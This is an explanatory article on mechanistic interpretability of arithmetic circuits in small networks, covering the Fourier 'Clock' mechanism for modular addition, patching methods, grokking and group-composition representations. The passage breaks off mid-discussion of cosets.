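# Exact but unfamiliar algorithms in neural networks, and why a clean mechanism need not be a humanly intuitive one

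## What is meant by an algorithm, a heuristic and a clean mechanism

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. A training procedure starts with random weights and adjusts them over many passes through a set of examples, until the outputs are mostly right. No one specifies the method the finished program uses. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to recover that method from the weights and the network's internal activity. Arithmetic is a common test case because the right answers are known for certain and several quite different procedures produce them.

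People can add hours on a clock in several ways. Six hours after 8 o'clock it is 2 o'clock. One person counts on from 8: 9, 10, 11, 12, 1, 2. Another adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then subtracts 12. A third pictures the hour hand at 8 and swings it half a turn. *Where Do Features Come From?* (Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar puzzle and adds another option, remembering the answer. An observer who saw only the answers could not tell which method a person had used, and the same is true of a network.

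Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. The numbers run from 0 to p − 1, where p is the modulus, and a sum that reaches p wraps round to 0. With a modulus of 113, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 − 113 = 13.

### The parts of a network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network on this task with p = 113. The network is a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, with a single layer. Its three input positions hold the number a, the number b and an equals sign.

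Each number enters the network as a one-hot input, a list of 113 entries that are all 0 except for a 1 marking which number it is. In this form, 8 is no closer to 9 than to 70. The embedding is a matrix with 128 rows and 113 columns. Multiplying it by a one-hot input picks out one column, which replaces the input with a list of 128 numbers. If some numbers are closer together than others inside the network, it is because training put that geometry into the columns.

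Attention carries information from one position to another. Each of the network's four attention heads gives every position a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the lists at those positions. It then multiplies that average by its own matrices and adds the result to the list at the equals sign. This last position now holds information about both a and b.

The next part is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, with 512 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a function called a ReLU, which leaves positive values alone and turns negative ones into 0. Without the ReLU, any number of stacked weighted sums would reduce to a single weighted sum. Two final matrices convert the 512 neuron values into 113 logits, one score for each possible answer, and the network outputs the answer with the highest logit. A large language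 model has the same kinds of parts, repeated over dozens of layers, and its logits are scores for every word or word fragment ("token") that could come next, including numbers.

### Numbers on circles

The person who turns the clock hand is treating numbers as angles. On a face with p evenly spaced marks, the number a sits a/p of the way round, at an angle of 2πa/p radians. If the circle has radius 1, that point has horizontal coordinate cos(2πa/p) and vertical coordinate sin(2πa/p). Wrapping needs no separate step, because moving fourteen marks round a twelve-mark circle ends at the same place as moving two.

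The numbers can also go round the circle k times instead of once, with the number a at angle 2πka/p, and k is then called the frequency of the circle. On a 12-hour clock with k = 5, successive numbers land on the marks 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1 and so on, so neighbours are far apart but each number still has its own mark. With k = 2, some numbers share a mark, as 1 and 7 do. With a prime modulus such as 113, no two numbers share a mark at any frequency from 1 to 112, which is convenient for experiments. A sine and cosine pair at any of these frequencies is a Fourier feature.

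A Fourier transform rewrites a list of values as a sum of such circles. Take any quantity in the network that depends on the input a, say one row of the embedding matrix. Its 113 values can always take the form

f(a) = m + Σ [αₖ cos(2πka/113) + βₖ sin(2πka/113)], with k running from 1 to 56.

The sum stops at 56 because frequency 113 − k traces the same circle as frequency k, but backwards. The 113 values become 113 coefficients (m, 56 α's and 56 β's), so the rewriting neither adds nor loses information, but it can expose a pattern. If nearly all the coefficients are close to zero, a few circles describe a list that looked like noise. This is how Nanda and colleagues recognised the Clock, the mechanism that adds two numbers by adding their angles.

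A messy spectrum may reflect the analyst's choice of transform as much as the network's mechanism. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) concerns networks that learn modular multiplication. Earlier analyses had found all frequencies in use and no tidy pattern, because they used a transform suited to addition. Multiplication has its own transform, which relies on writing numbers as powers. Modulo 7, for example, the numbers 1 to 6 are all powers of 3: 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds the exponents 2 and 3 and gets 3⁵, which is 5, the remainder of 12 after division by 7. When the analysis orders the numbers by exponent, the network's embedding is sparse.

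### How researchers take a mechanism apart

A network can contain structure that it does not use, so finding a pattern does not show that the network relies on it. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the embedding had six prominent frequencies, but the later layers made significant use of only five. Researchers therefore interfere with a component to find out what it does.

The crudest way is ablation. Zero ablation sets a component's output to 0, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network. If performance collapses, something depended on the component, but ablation does not show what. When a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its internal activity also reflects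 that the sentence is English and that it states a fact about a place, and losing any of this information could spoil the answer.

Patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activity, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing one component's activity with the saved version. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so the replacement leaves the information they share intact. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark.

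The conclusion depends on the direction of the transplant. Inserting activity from a run without the behaviour into a run that has it tests whether the component is necessary, while the reverse transplant tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. When either of two components is enough on its own, disrupting just one changes nothing, so both look unnecessary. Both look useless in the reverse test if the behaviour needs them together, because restoring only one has no effect. In real models, backup components sometimes compensate when a researcher disables the main one, and in one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, they made up about 70% of the lost effect. All such results hold only for the kind of prompt tested.

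*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) describes a further limit on experiments that patch one component at a time. Suppose component A feeds component B, and their outputs a and b normally lie on the line b = ma + c. Patching A moves the pair along that line. Patching B leaves a at its original value a₀. The product (a − a₀)(b − ma − c) is zero in both cases, so two accounts of the network that differ by a multiple of this product fit every one-at-a-time measurement equally well. Patching both components together distinguishes the accounts, because they predict different results when both change. It is less clear how often this misleads researchers in practice. In a well-studied part of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, changing an upstream component altered the effect of a downstream one by only 2.62% of its typical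 size in the median run, though Kadu and colleagues treat that result as exploratory.

A set of components that together perform a task is a circuit. The usual test of a proposed circuit is to ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, express this as a score called faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (whole model − everything ablated).

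Each term is the logit of the right answer divided by the largest logit. A score of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the whole model, and a score of 0 means it does no better than a model with every component averaged out.

High faithfulness shows where a computation happens, but not what the computation is. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation reproduces the model's outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the model's. For example, "add, then subtract 12" matches every answer given by someone who adds hours by turning a clock hand, but it doesn't describe the steps they take.

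### Algorithms and bags of heuristics

An algorithm, in the ordinary sense, is a finite description of operations and their order, distinct from any program that carries it out. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, illustrates this with Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One textbook version repeatedly takes a remainder, and another computes each remainder by repeated subtraction. Any program that follows the second version also follows the first, but a program can follow the first and compute remainders some other way. How specific an algorithm is therefore depends on how detailed its description is.

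To describe neural networks, Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the goal of a computation, the algorithm with its representations, and the physical implementation. In the clock example, the goal is a sum modulo 12, and counting, subtracting and turning are different algorithms for it. A network's implementation consists of matrix multiplications and nonlinear functions. Researchers can inspect all of these directly, but they have to discover the algorithm.

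"Heuristic" is a looser word than "algorithm", and in computer science the two overlap. *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (2026) describes heuristic algorithms as the normal recourse for problems where computer scientists believe that no efficient method solves every case. Interpretability researchers draw a sharper contrast. Nikankin and colleagues ask whether language models do arithmetic with robust, reusable algorithms, like the column addition children learn, or memorise the sums in their training data, and conclude that they do neither. They describe a bag of heuristics, many simple rules that each respond to some pattern in the numbers and slightly raise the logits of answers that fit it. A neuron might respond when both numbers in an addition are odd and raise the logits of even answers. No single rule determines the result, but their effects add up. They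 contrast this unordered collection with a "single, cohesive algorithm", which they expect to be robust, unlike the bag.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) draw a similar distinction from a philosophical perspective in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They say a model has principled understanding when it stops relying on memorised cases and implements a compact procedure that gives the right output for a whole class of inputs. They rank shallow heuristics lower, and expect such procedures and heuristics to coexist within one model.

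Researchers identify heuristics in different ways. Nikankin and colleagues use what a neuron responds to and how it affects the output. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, use the task. They call a cue heuristic if a rule based on that cue alone gives a wrong answer somewhere in the full range of inputs. The numeral is such a cue, because the rule "choose the larger numeral" ranks 110 cm above 1.2 m. This definition applies to each cue separately and does not specify how accurate a weighted combination of many cues might be.

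### Precision, generality and intuitiveness

One objection to the contrast between algorithms and heuristics is that it runs together three properties of a mechanism.

Precision is how reliably a mechanism gives the right answer on the inputs it is meant for, and by what margin. The margin is the gap between the logit of the right answer and the highest logit of any wrong answer. A network that gives the right answer a logit of 10 and the next-highest answer 9.9 is correct, but a slight disturbance could change its answer.

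Generality covers both how far beyond its training examples a mechanism keeps working and the range of inputs it works on. Nanda and colleagues tested the first by training their network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and testing it on the rest. But nobody could test the network on the number 200, because its one-hot input has no position for that number.

A mechanism is intuitive to the extent that it resembles what a person would think of or be taught. Column addition is highly intuitive to anyone who learned it at school. Intuitiveness depends partly on the person and can change with education.

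A clean mechanism is precise and compact, whether or not people find it intuitive. Compact means that a short description accounts for a great deal of behaviour, as the equation of an ideal pendulum, together with the pendulum's starting position and speed, accounts for any number of later observations. A mechanism is legible if a trained reader can follow it and use it for prediction once someone has explained it, even if it is unfamiliar. Compactness does not guarantee legibility. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is a compressed version of some data but generally doesn't help anyone understand them. They do conjecture, however, that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and consider it a necessary assumption of mechanistic interpretability.

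## Adding by rotation: the modular addition network

The best evidence that training can produce an exact algorithm is the small transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113. They gave it no rule for addition, only about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers with their answers. Training adjusted its weights 40,000 times, using all of those pairs each time.

The adjustments were determined by the loss, which measures error, and by weight decay. To compute the loss, the procedure turns the logits into probabilities, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the right answer. The loss is ln 113, about 4.73, when the probability is spread evenly over all 113 answers, and falls close to 0 when nearly all of it is on the right answer. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each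 step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the loss.

The network soon answered all its training pairs correctly, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low for thousands of steps. After around 10,000 steps, that accuracy rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Memorising the training pairs could not have produced this result. A network that had memorised 9 + 7 might also get 7 + 9 right, since order doesn't matter in addition, but only about 30% of the unseen pairs appeared in reverse order in the training set.

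### The Clock, step by step

Nanda and colleagues called the method they found Fourier multiplication. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called it Clock and compared it to working out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 will end at 1. In the formulas below, w is 2πk/p, the angle between consecutive numbers on a circle of frequency k.

The embedding first places both inputs on the circle, replacing a with the pair (cos(wa), sin(wa)) and b with (cos(wb), sin(wb)). The network does not have to calculate these values, because training can store them in the embedding matrix.

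The next step adds the two angles, using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

These are the coordinates of the point reached by starting at a and turning through the angle of b. Adding the angles is the hard step for a network because it requires multiplying a value that depends on a by one that depends on b, which weighted sums alone cannot do.

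The network never needs to convert the resulting angle back into a number. Instead, it scores every candidate answer c with a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For any particular c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the output weights can store them and the score is a weighted sum of two values that the network already has. Finally, the network adds up the scores from its different circles:

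logit of c = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), summed over the frequencies k in use,

where αₖ is a positive number that sets how much each frequency counts. When p is prime, each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only if a + b − c is a multiple of p, which is true of exactly one candidate. The formula therefore gives the right answer the highest logit for every pair, including all the pairs that were missing from the training set.

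### An example with 13 numbers

Take p = 13, a = 9 and b = 7. The ordinary sum is 16, so the right answer is 3. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 360/13 or about 27.7 degrees apart, which puts 9 at 249.2 degrees and 7 at 193.8 degrees. The embedding supplies their coordinates:

cos and sin for 9: −0.3546 and −0.9350

cos and sin for 7: −0.9709 and −0.2393

The identities then give the coordinates of the sum:

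cos: (−0.3546)(−0.9709) − (−0.9350)(−0.2393) = 0.3443 − 0.2238 = 0.1205

sin: (−0.9350)(−0.9709) + (−0.3546)(−0.2393) = 0.9078 + 0.0849 = 0.9927

This point is at 83.1 degrees, the same angle as the number 3. Each candidate's score is the cosine of the angle between it and this point, so 3 scores 1, only 0.11 more than its neighbours, 2 and 4, which score 0.89.

A second circle has frequency 5, so consecutive numbers are about 138.5 degrees apart on it. The table shows the scores on each circle and their total, which is rounded after adding.

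| Candidate | Distance from 3 | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 | 0.89 | −0.75 | 0.14 |
| 1 and 5 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| 0 and 6 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 7 and 12 | 4 | −0.35 | −0.97 | −1.33 |
| 8 and 11 | 5 | −0.75 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| 9 and 10 | 6 | −0.97 | −0.35 | −1.33 |

The wrong answers that score highest on one circle score poorly on the other. On the frequency-5 circle, 8 and 11 are right next to 3, but on the frequency-1 circle they are far from it. The best wrong answers now total 0.69 against 2.00 for the right one, a margin of 1.31.

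No other single frequency would do better. Because the modulus is prime, changing the frequency rearranges the numbers around the circle but leaves the same 13 points, so some wrong answer always scores 0.89. Combining frequencies raises the margin by an amount that depends on which ones are used. Pairing frequency 1 with frequency 2 raises it only to 0.55, because 2 and 4 remain fairly close to 3 on both circles. The best partner for frequency 1 is frequency 5. Using all six distinct frequencies would give the right answer a total of 6 and every other candidate exactly −0.5.

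### Why the network uses several frequencies

The problem is much worse with 113 numbers, because neighbouring points are only 3.2 degrees apart and a single cosine gives a margin of about 0.0015. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with frequency 14, one of the five their network used. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at that frequency, almost as much as the right answer. But it scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two frequencies rules it out. An answer that is wrong by 16 is harder to reject because it scores 0.994 at frequency 14 and 0.961 at frequency 35, but its score at frequency 52 is well below zero.

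If all five of the network's frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, scores 2.59. The margin of 2.41 is about 1,500 times the margin from a single frequency.

A network could also widen a small margin by multiplying all its logits by a large number, but weight decay penalizes the large weights this requires. The trained network had a loss of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so it gave the right answer a probability of about 0.9999998. To match that, an ideal Clock with one frequency would have to multiply its cosine by about 10,000, while one with the five frequencies would need a factor of only about 7. The wider margin also makes the mechanism tolerant of errors. A trained network only approximates sines and cosines, and with the single-frequency margin of 0.0015, a tiny error could change the answer.

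### Evidence that the network works this way

The first piece of evidence is that the network uses only a few frequencies. Six of the 56 stand out in the embedding, and the later layers use five of these, namely 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The MLP's 512 neurons affect the logits through what is effectively a single matrix, and the cosines and sines of the same five frequencies, ten waves in all, approximate this matrix with an error of less than 0.55% of its size.

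If the network is a Clock, the neurons should supply each of those ten waves with a particular quantity, either cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)). Nanda and colleagues measured what the neurons actually supplied for every pair of inputs. For the cosine at frequency 14, it was mainly

44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb).

The addition identity requires two products of equal size and opposite sign, and the network's products match this to within about 2%. For each of the ten waves, the predicted term alone explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance across input pairs.

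The Clock formula also describes the final logits compactly and precisely. The network produces 113 logits for each of the 12,769 pairs, over 1.4 million values in total. The formula explained 95% of their variance with only five fitted numbers, one αₖ for each frequency.

Most individual neurons depend mainly on one frequency. For 433 of the 512, a formula containing waves of one frequency and products of two such waves explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activity. When Nanda and colleagues grouped these neurons by frequency, each group affected the logits almost entirely through the cosine and sine of its own frequency. The network therefore runs five Clocks in parallel, one for each frequency, and adds their results only at the end.

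#### Where the multiplication happens

Part of the multiplication takes place in the attention heads. Each head divides its attention between a and b, with almost nothing left for the equals sign. Call the weight on a ½ + d, so that the weight on b is ½ − d. Nanda and colleagues found that d is very nearly g(a) − g(b), where g is a wave of a single frequency. This fit explained 98% to 99% of the variance in each of the four heads. If the head carries the values v(a) and v(b) from the two positions, its output is

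(½ + d)v(a) + (½ − d)v(b) = ½[v(a) + v(b)] + [g(a) − g(b)][v(a) − v(b)].

Multiplying out the last two brackets gives terms such as g(a)v(b), a wave in a times a wave in b, which is the kind of product the identities require.

Two of the heads supply such products, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The remaining two have opposite attention patterns but carry almost the same values, so their products cancel out and together they make the original waves larger. The products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must therefore arise in the MLP. Nanda and colleagues inferred this step without observing it. They could see which waves went into the neurons and which products came out, but, as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out, they did not explain how the ReLUs turn the waves into products.

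#### What happens when parts are removed or replaced

To test whether the network relies on this structure, Nanda and colleagues altered it in several ways and measured the loss each time.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the part of the neurons' activity that feeds the ten waves | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove every frequency except the five from the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
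| Keep only the cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) terms in the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with the five-number Clock formula | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the part of the neurons' activity that feeds the ten waves | 5.27 |

The last row shows that the network depends on these waves. Without them, its loss is higher than the 4.73 it would get by treating all answers as equally likely. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other single frequency did no harm.

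The middle rows are more surprising, because the network does better when parts of it are removed. The Clock formula leaves 5% of the variance in the logits unexplained. Discarding this remainder cuts the loss to about a fifth of its original value, which suggests that the remainder hurts performance on balance and isn't a further method that the analysis overlooked. The network is best described as a Clock plus noise too small to change the answers.

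### Other networks with the same mechanism

To test whether the result held beyond one network, Nanda and colleagues trained four more from different random starting weights. Each used its own set of three or four frequencies. Removing those frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it, as in the original network. They also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the share of pairs used for training, and report that every network that trained with weight decay and generalised used some version of the Clock.

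The Clock formula explained between 84% and 99% of the variance in the logits in most of these networks, but only 64% in one that trained on 80% of the pairs. In networks that trained with dropout instead of weight decay, it explained 71% to 89%. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, which may encourage a network to keep redundant copies of what it computes. The dropout networks used between five and nine frequencies, and their embeddings were not sparse.

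Building on this work, Zhong and colleagues confirmed the Clock in a similar transformer with a modulus of 59. The transformer still got every answer right when they reduced its embedding to three circles. They also found that networks with fixed, uniform attention use a variant called the Pizza, which averages the two points instead of adding their angles.

The same products have also been found in diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained such models on pictures of the letters A to W, which stood for the numbers 0 to 22. Given pictures of two letters, the model had to draw the letter for their sum modulo 23. Kim and colleagues kept both orders of each test pair out of the training set, so the model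 could not succeed by recognising a pair it had seen in reverse, and it still showed grokking. In the simplest version, with one fixed picture per letter, it relied on frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. The activity entering its MLP contained the products from the addition identities, and the expected combinations explained 87% to 96% of the variance in the directions that Kim and colleagues examined. No other frequency accounted for more than about 1%.

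### How training arrives at the Clock

Nanda and colleagues show that the network had been building the Clock for most of the time before its accuracy rose suddenly at around step 10,000. During training, they tracked restricted loss, which is the loss when the logits may use only the five final frequencies, and excluded loss, which is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed.

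For the first 1,400 steps, removing the five frequencies made little difference, because the network was memorising. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was increasingly using the Clock to answer its training pairs, even though its accuracy on unseen pairs had barely changed. After step 9,400, weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution, and accuracy on unseen pairs then jumped. The Clock had been in place before that, but the memorised answers had outweighed its output.

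The delay depends on the share of pairs used for training. Networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised immediately, while those trained on 20% or less had still not generalised after 40,000 steps. Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorising needs larger weights as the number of training pairs grows, whereas the Clock needs weights of the same size however many pairs there are, so beyond some point weight decay favours the Clock.

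That explains why training ends in a general method, but not why the method consists of separate circles. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* using a simpler network, with one layer of 512 neurons and no attention. They trained it on all pairs modulo 23. Each neuron's random initial weights contain a little of every frequency, but by the end of training they follow a nearly perfect cosine of one frequency. Together, the neurons cover all 11 distinct frequencies.

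He and colleagues trace this to how frequencies grow within a neuron. A frequency grows faster if it is already large, and also if the neuron's input and output waves at that frequency are already well aligned. A small initial lead therefore compounds until one frequency dominates. Their main proofs cover networks that start from small random weights and square each neuron's input instead of applying a ReLU. In experiments with ReLU networks trained on only 75% of the pairs, the loss on unseen pairs dropped sharply as the leading frequency in each neuron kept growing and weight decay removed the others. This agrees with Nanda and colleagues' account, in which a rough version of the mechanism forms first and weight decay then cleans it up.

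Chance thus decides which frequencies a network ends up with, and nothing guarantees that every neuron will settle on one. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proves that a single ReLU neuron trained on the full addition table without weight decay can fail to settle on a frequency. From some starting weights, the neuron soon stops responding to any input, and its weights stop changing. From others, it ends up responding to just one pair of inputs, effectively memorising one entry in the table. In the cases that Memana works out exactly, the neuron's weights are spread evenly over all frequencies, so with p = 13 each of the six frequencies would have a sixth of the total. Random initialisation has a positive probability of producing such starting weights.

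This result doesn't conflict with what happens in networks of hundreds of neurons, because a single neuron could not learn the whole table. But it does mean the task alone is not enough to produce clean frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found further evidence for this when they removed weight decay without replacing it. The network memorised its training pairs and showed no sign of forming the Clock.

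## Combining symmetries by multiplying matrices: networks that learn group composition

Adding hours by turning a clock hand is one case of the more general task of combining actions. Reshuffling a row of books is another, and *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of twisting a Rubik's Cube. In each case, performing two actions in turn has the same effect as a single action of the same kind, and a network can learn to find that action.

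*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that networks compose actions by representing each one as a matrix and multiplying the matrices, and that the Clock is a special case of this method. Stander, Yu and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same task, and *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024) reported a different mechanism that uses almost no matrix multiplication.

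### Six ways of rearranging three objects

Suppose three books stand in places 1, 2 and 3 on a shelf. There are six ways to rearrange them. One leaves them in place, three swap a pair of books, and two move every book one place right or left, with the book at the end moving to the opposite end.

Doing one rearrangement and then another always gives one of the same six. We write ab for the result of doing b first and then a. The order can matter. If the books start as ABC, swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 gives BCA, while making the same swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

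These six rearrangements form a group called S3, the symmetric group on three objects. A group is a set of actions in which combining any two gives another member of the set. One action, the identity, changes nothing, and every action c has an inverse, c⁻¹, that undoes it. When three actions follow one another, the result is the same whether the first two or the last two are combined first. S5, the group of rearrangements of five objects, has 120 members, and S6 has 720. The numbers from 0 to p − 1 also form a group under addition modulo p, called a cyclic group, in which the order of adding two numbers doesn't affect the result.

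### Turning rearrangements into matrices

A representation gives every member g of a group a matrix, written ρ(g), so that multiplying matrices matches combining actions:

ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).

To find one for S3, move the books from the shelf to the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin, with corner 1 at 0 degrees, corner 2 at 120 and corner 3 at 240. Every rearrangement is now a rotation or a reflection of the triangle, and a 2 × 2 matrix describes each of these. With a semicolon between the rows, two of the six are:

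R, the rotation that takes corner 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1: [−0.5, −0.866; 0.866, −0.5]

F, the reflection that swaps corners 2 and 3: [1, 0; 0, −1]

A representation is irreducible if it does not split into smaller ones. The 3 × 3 matrices that shuffle a list of three numbers also represent S3, but they split into two parts. Shuffling a list of three equal numbers changes nothing, so these lists form a one-dimensional part, and the other two dimensions give the 2 × 2 matrices of the triangle. These split no further, because no line through the centre stays in place under all six symmetries. S3 has two other irreducible representations, both made of single numbers. The trivial representation assigns 1 to every member. The sign representation assigns −1 to rearrangements that take an odd number of swaps, which in S3 are the three swaps themselves, and 1 to the rest.

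The trace of a matrix is the sum of the entries on its diagonal from top left to bottom right. The character of a representation is the list of traces of its matrices. For the triangle's symmetries, the trace is 2 for the identity, −1 for either rotation and 0 for any reflection.

### Reading the answer from a trace

In the mechanism that Chughtai and colleagues describe, the embedding stores ρ(a) and ρ(b) for every possible input, and the neurons multiply them to get ρ(ab). The network then scores each candidate answer c:

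logit of c = trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹) = trace of ρ(abc⁻¹).

If c is the right answer, c⁻¹ undoes ab, so the matrix for abc⁻¹ is the identity. It has a 1 in each of its d diagonal positions, so its trace is d. No other matrix in the representation reaches this value. Repeating any action in a finite group enough times returns everything to the start, so the eigenvalues of its matrix, the factors by which it multiplies certain special directions, all have absolute value 1. The trace is the sum of d such numbers, and it reaches d only if all of them equal 1, which makes the matrix the identity. The right answer therefore gives a larger trace than any other, as long as different members of the group have different matrices.

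Take a = R and b = F, so that the network has to reflect the triangle and then rotate it. The product of the matrices is

ρ(ab) = [−0.5, 0.866; 0.866, 0.5],

which is the reflection that swaps corners 1 and 2. To score the candidate F, which is its own inverse, multiply this matrix by F and add the diagonal entries: (−0.5)(1) + (0.5)(−1) = −1. The six candidates score as follows.

| Candidate c | What abc⁻¹ is | Score |
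|---|---|---|
| Swap 1 and 2 (right answer) | Identity | 2 |
| Either of the other swaps | Rotation | −1 |
| Identity or either rotation | Reflection | 0 |

The margin is 2. The sign representation could not solve the task alone, because it gives all three swaps the same score of 1 and the other candidates −1. Adding its scores to those in the table raises the margin to 3, since the right answer then scores 3 and the best wrong answers score 0. Networks can combine representations in this way, just as the modular addition network combined frequencies.

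Those frequencies are in fact representations of the cyclic group. At frequency k, the number a corresponds to a rotation through the angle wa, with the matrix

[cos(wa), −sin(wa); sin(wa), cos(wa)].

Multiplying the rotation matrix for a by the one for b gives cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) in the top left corner, which equals cos(w(a + b)) by the addition identity that the Clock uses. The trace of a 2×2 rotation matrix is twice the cosine of its angle, so the score of c is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), the Clock formula apart from the factor of 2. Each frequency corresponds to a separate irreducible representation, and the Clock's trigonometry is matrix multiplication written out entry by entry.

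### The evidence for matrix multiplication

Chughtai and colleagues tested this account mainly on S5. They trained a network with a single layer of 128 neurons on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs, and it showed the same delayed jump in accuracy as the modular addition network. It had separate embeddings for a and b, because order matters in S5.

This network used two representations, the sign and the standard. The standard representation comes from the 5 × 5 matrices that shuffle a list of five numbers. Removing the direction in which all five are equal leaves 4 × 4 matrices with 16 entries each. The embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible independent directions, one for the sign and 16 for the standard representation. Of the 128 neurons, 119 belonged to the standard representation, 7 belonged to the sign, and 2 never fired.

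Chughtai and colleagues could reconstruct the matrices of the standard representation almost exactly from the neurons' activity, which included the entries of ρ(ab). These entries accounted for only 11% of the variance in the neurons for that representation, and most of the rest came from ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately. But removing the ρ(a) and ρ(b) parts did not change the loss, while removing the standard ρ(ab) part raised it from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, worse than guessing. Replacing the relevant activity with exact matrix entries cut the loss by 70%.

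The match with the final logits was looser. The two characters explained 85% of the variance in this network's logits, but only 39% to 60% in three other S5 networks of the same design. Chughtai and colleagues attributed the shortfall to the ReLUs, which can only approximate multiplication.

"A Toy Model of Universality" explains exactly how the ReLUs multiply only for the sign representation, where every entry is 1 or −1. One pair of neurons responds when the signs of a and b agree, and another pair responds when they differ, so subtracting the second pair's activity from the first pair's gives a multiple of the product. The researchers expected the 4 × 4 case to work similarly but did not work it out. They still found the same overall pattern in seven groups and two network designs, though which representations the networks learned varied between training runs.

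### The rival account: cosets

Stander and colleagues copied this setup and trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6. They explain the networks using subgroups, which are smaller groups within a group. In S3, the identity and the swap of places 2 and 3 form a subgroup, since neither moves the book in place 1.

A coset is the set formed by combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed action. If the fixed action swaps places 1 and 2, applying it last gives a left coset, which contains the two rearrangements that move the book from place 1 to place 2. Applying it first gives a right coset, which contains the two rearrangements that move the book from place 2 to place 1. So the rearrangements in a left coset of this subgroup all send the book in place 1 to the same place, while those in a right coset all bring the same book to place 1.

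This is enough to test a combined rearrangement without multiplying any matrices. One example that Stander and colleagues give amounts to a neuron that detects whether ab moves the book from place 5 to place 1. On the way, b puts the book in some intermediate place. The neuron adds two values:

| Intermediate place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if b moves the book from place 5 here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
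| Value if a moves the book from here to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If b moves the book from 5 to 2 and a moves it from 2 to 1, the values sum to zero. If the intermediate places differ, the sum is not zero. A ReLU passes on only positive sums, so another neuron with the signs reversed covers the negative ones. When either neuron fires, ab cannot move the book from 5 to 1, and the output weights favour answers that move it elsewhere. S5 has 25 such combinations of starting and final places, and together they are enough to identify the right answer by elimination.

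Stander and colleagues measured how closely a neuron follows the cosets of a subgroup H:

C = (sum of the variances within each coset of H) / (variance over the whole group).
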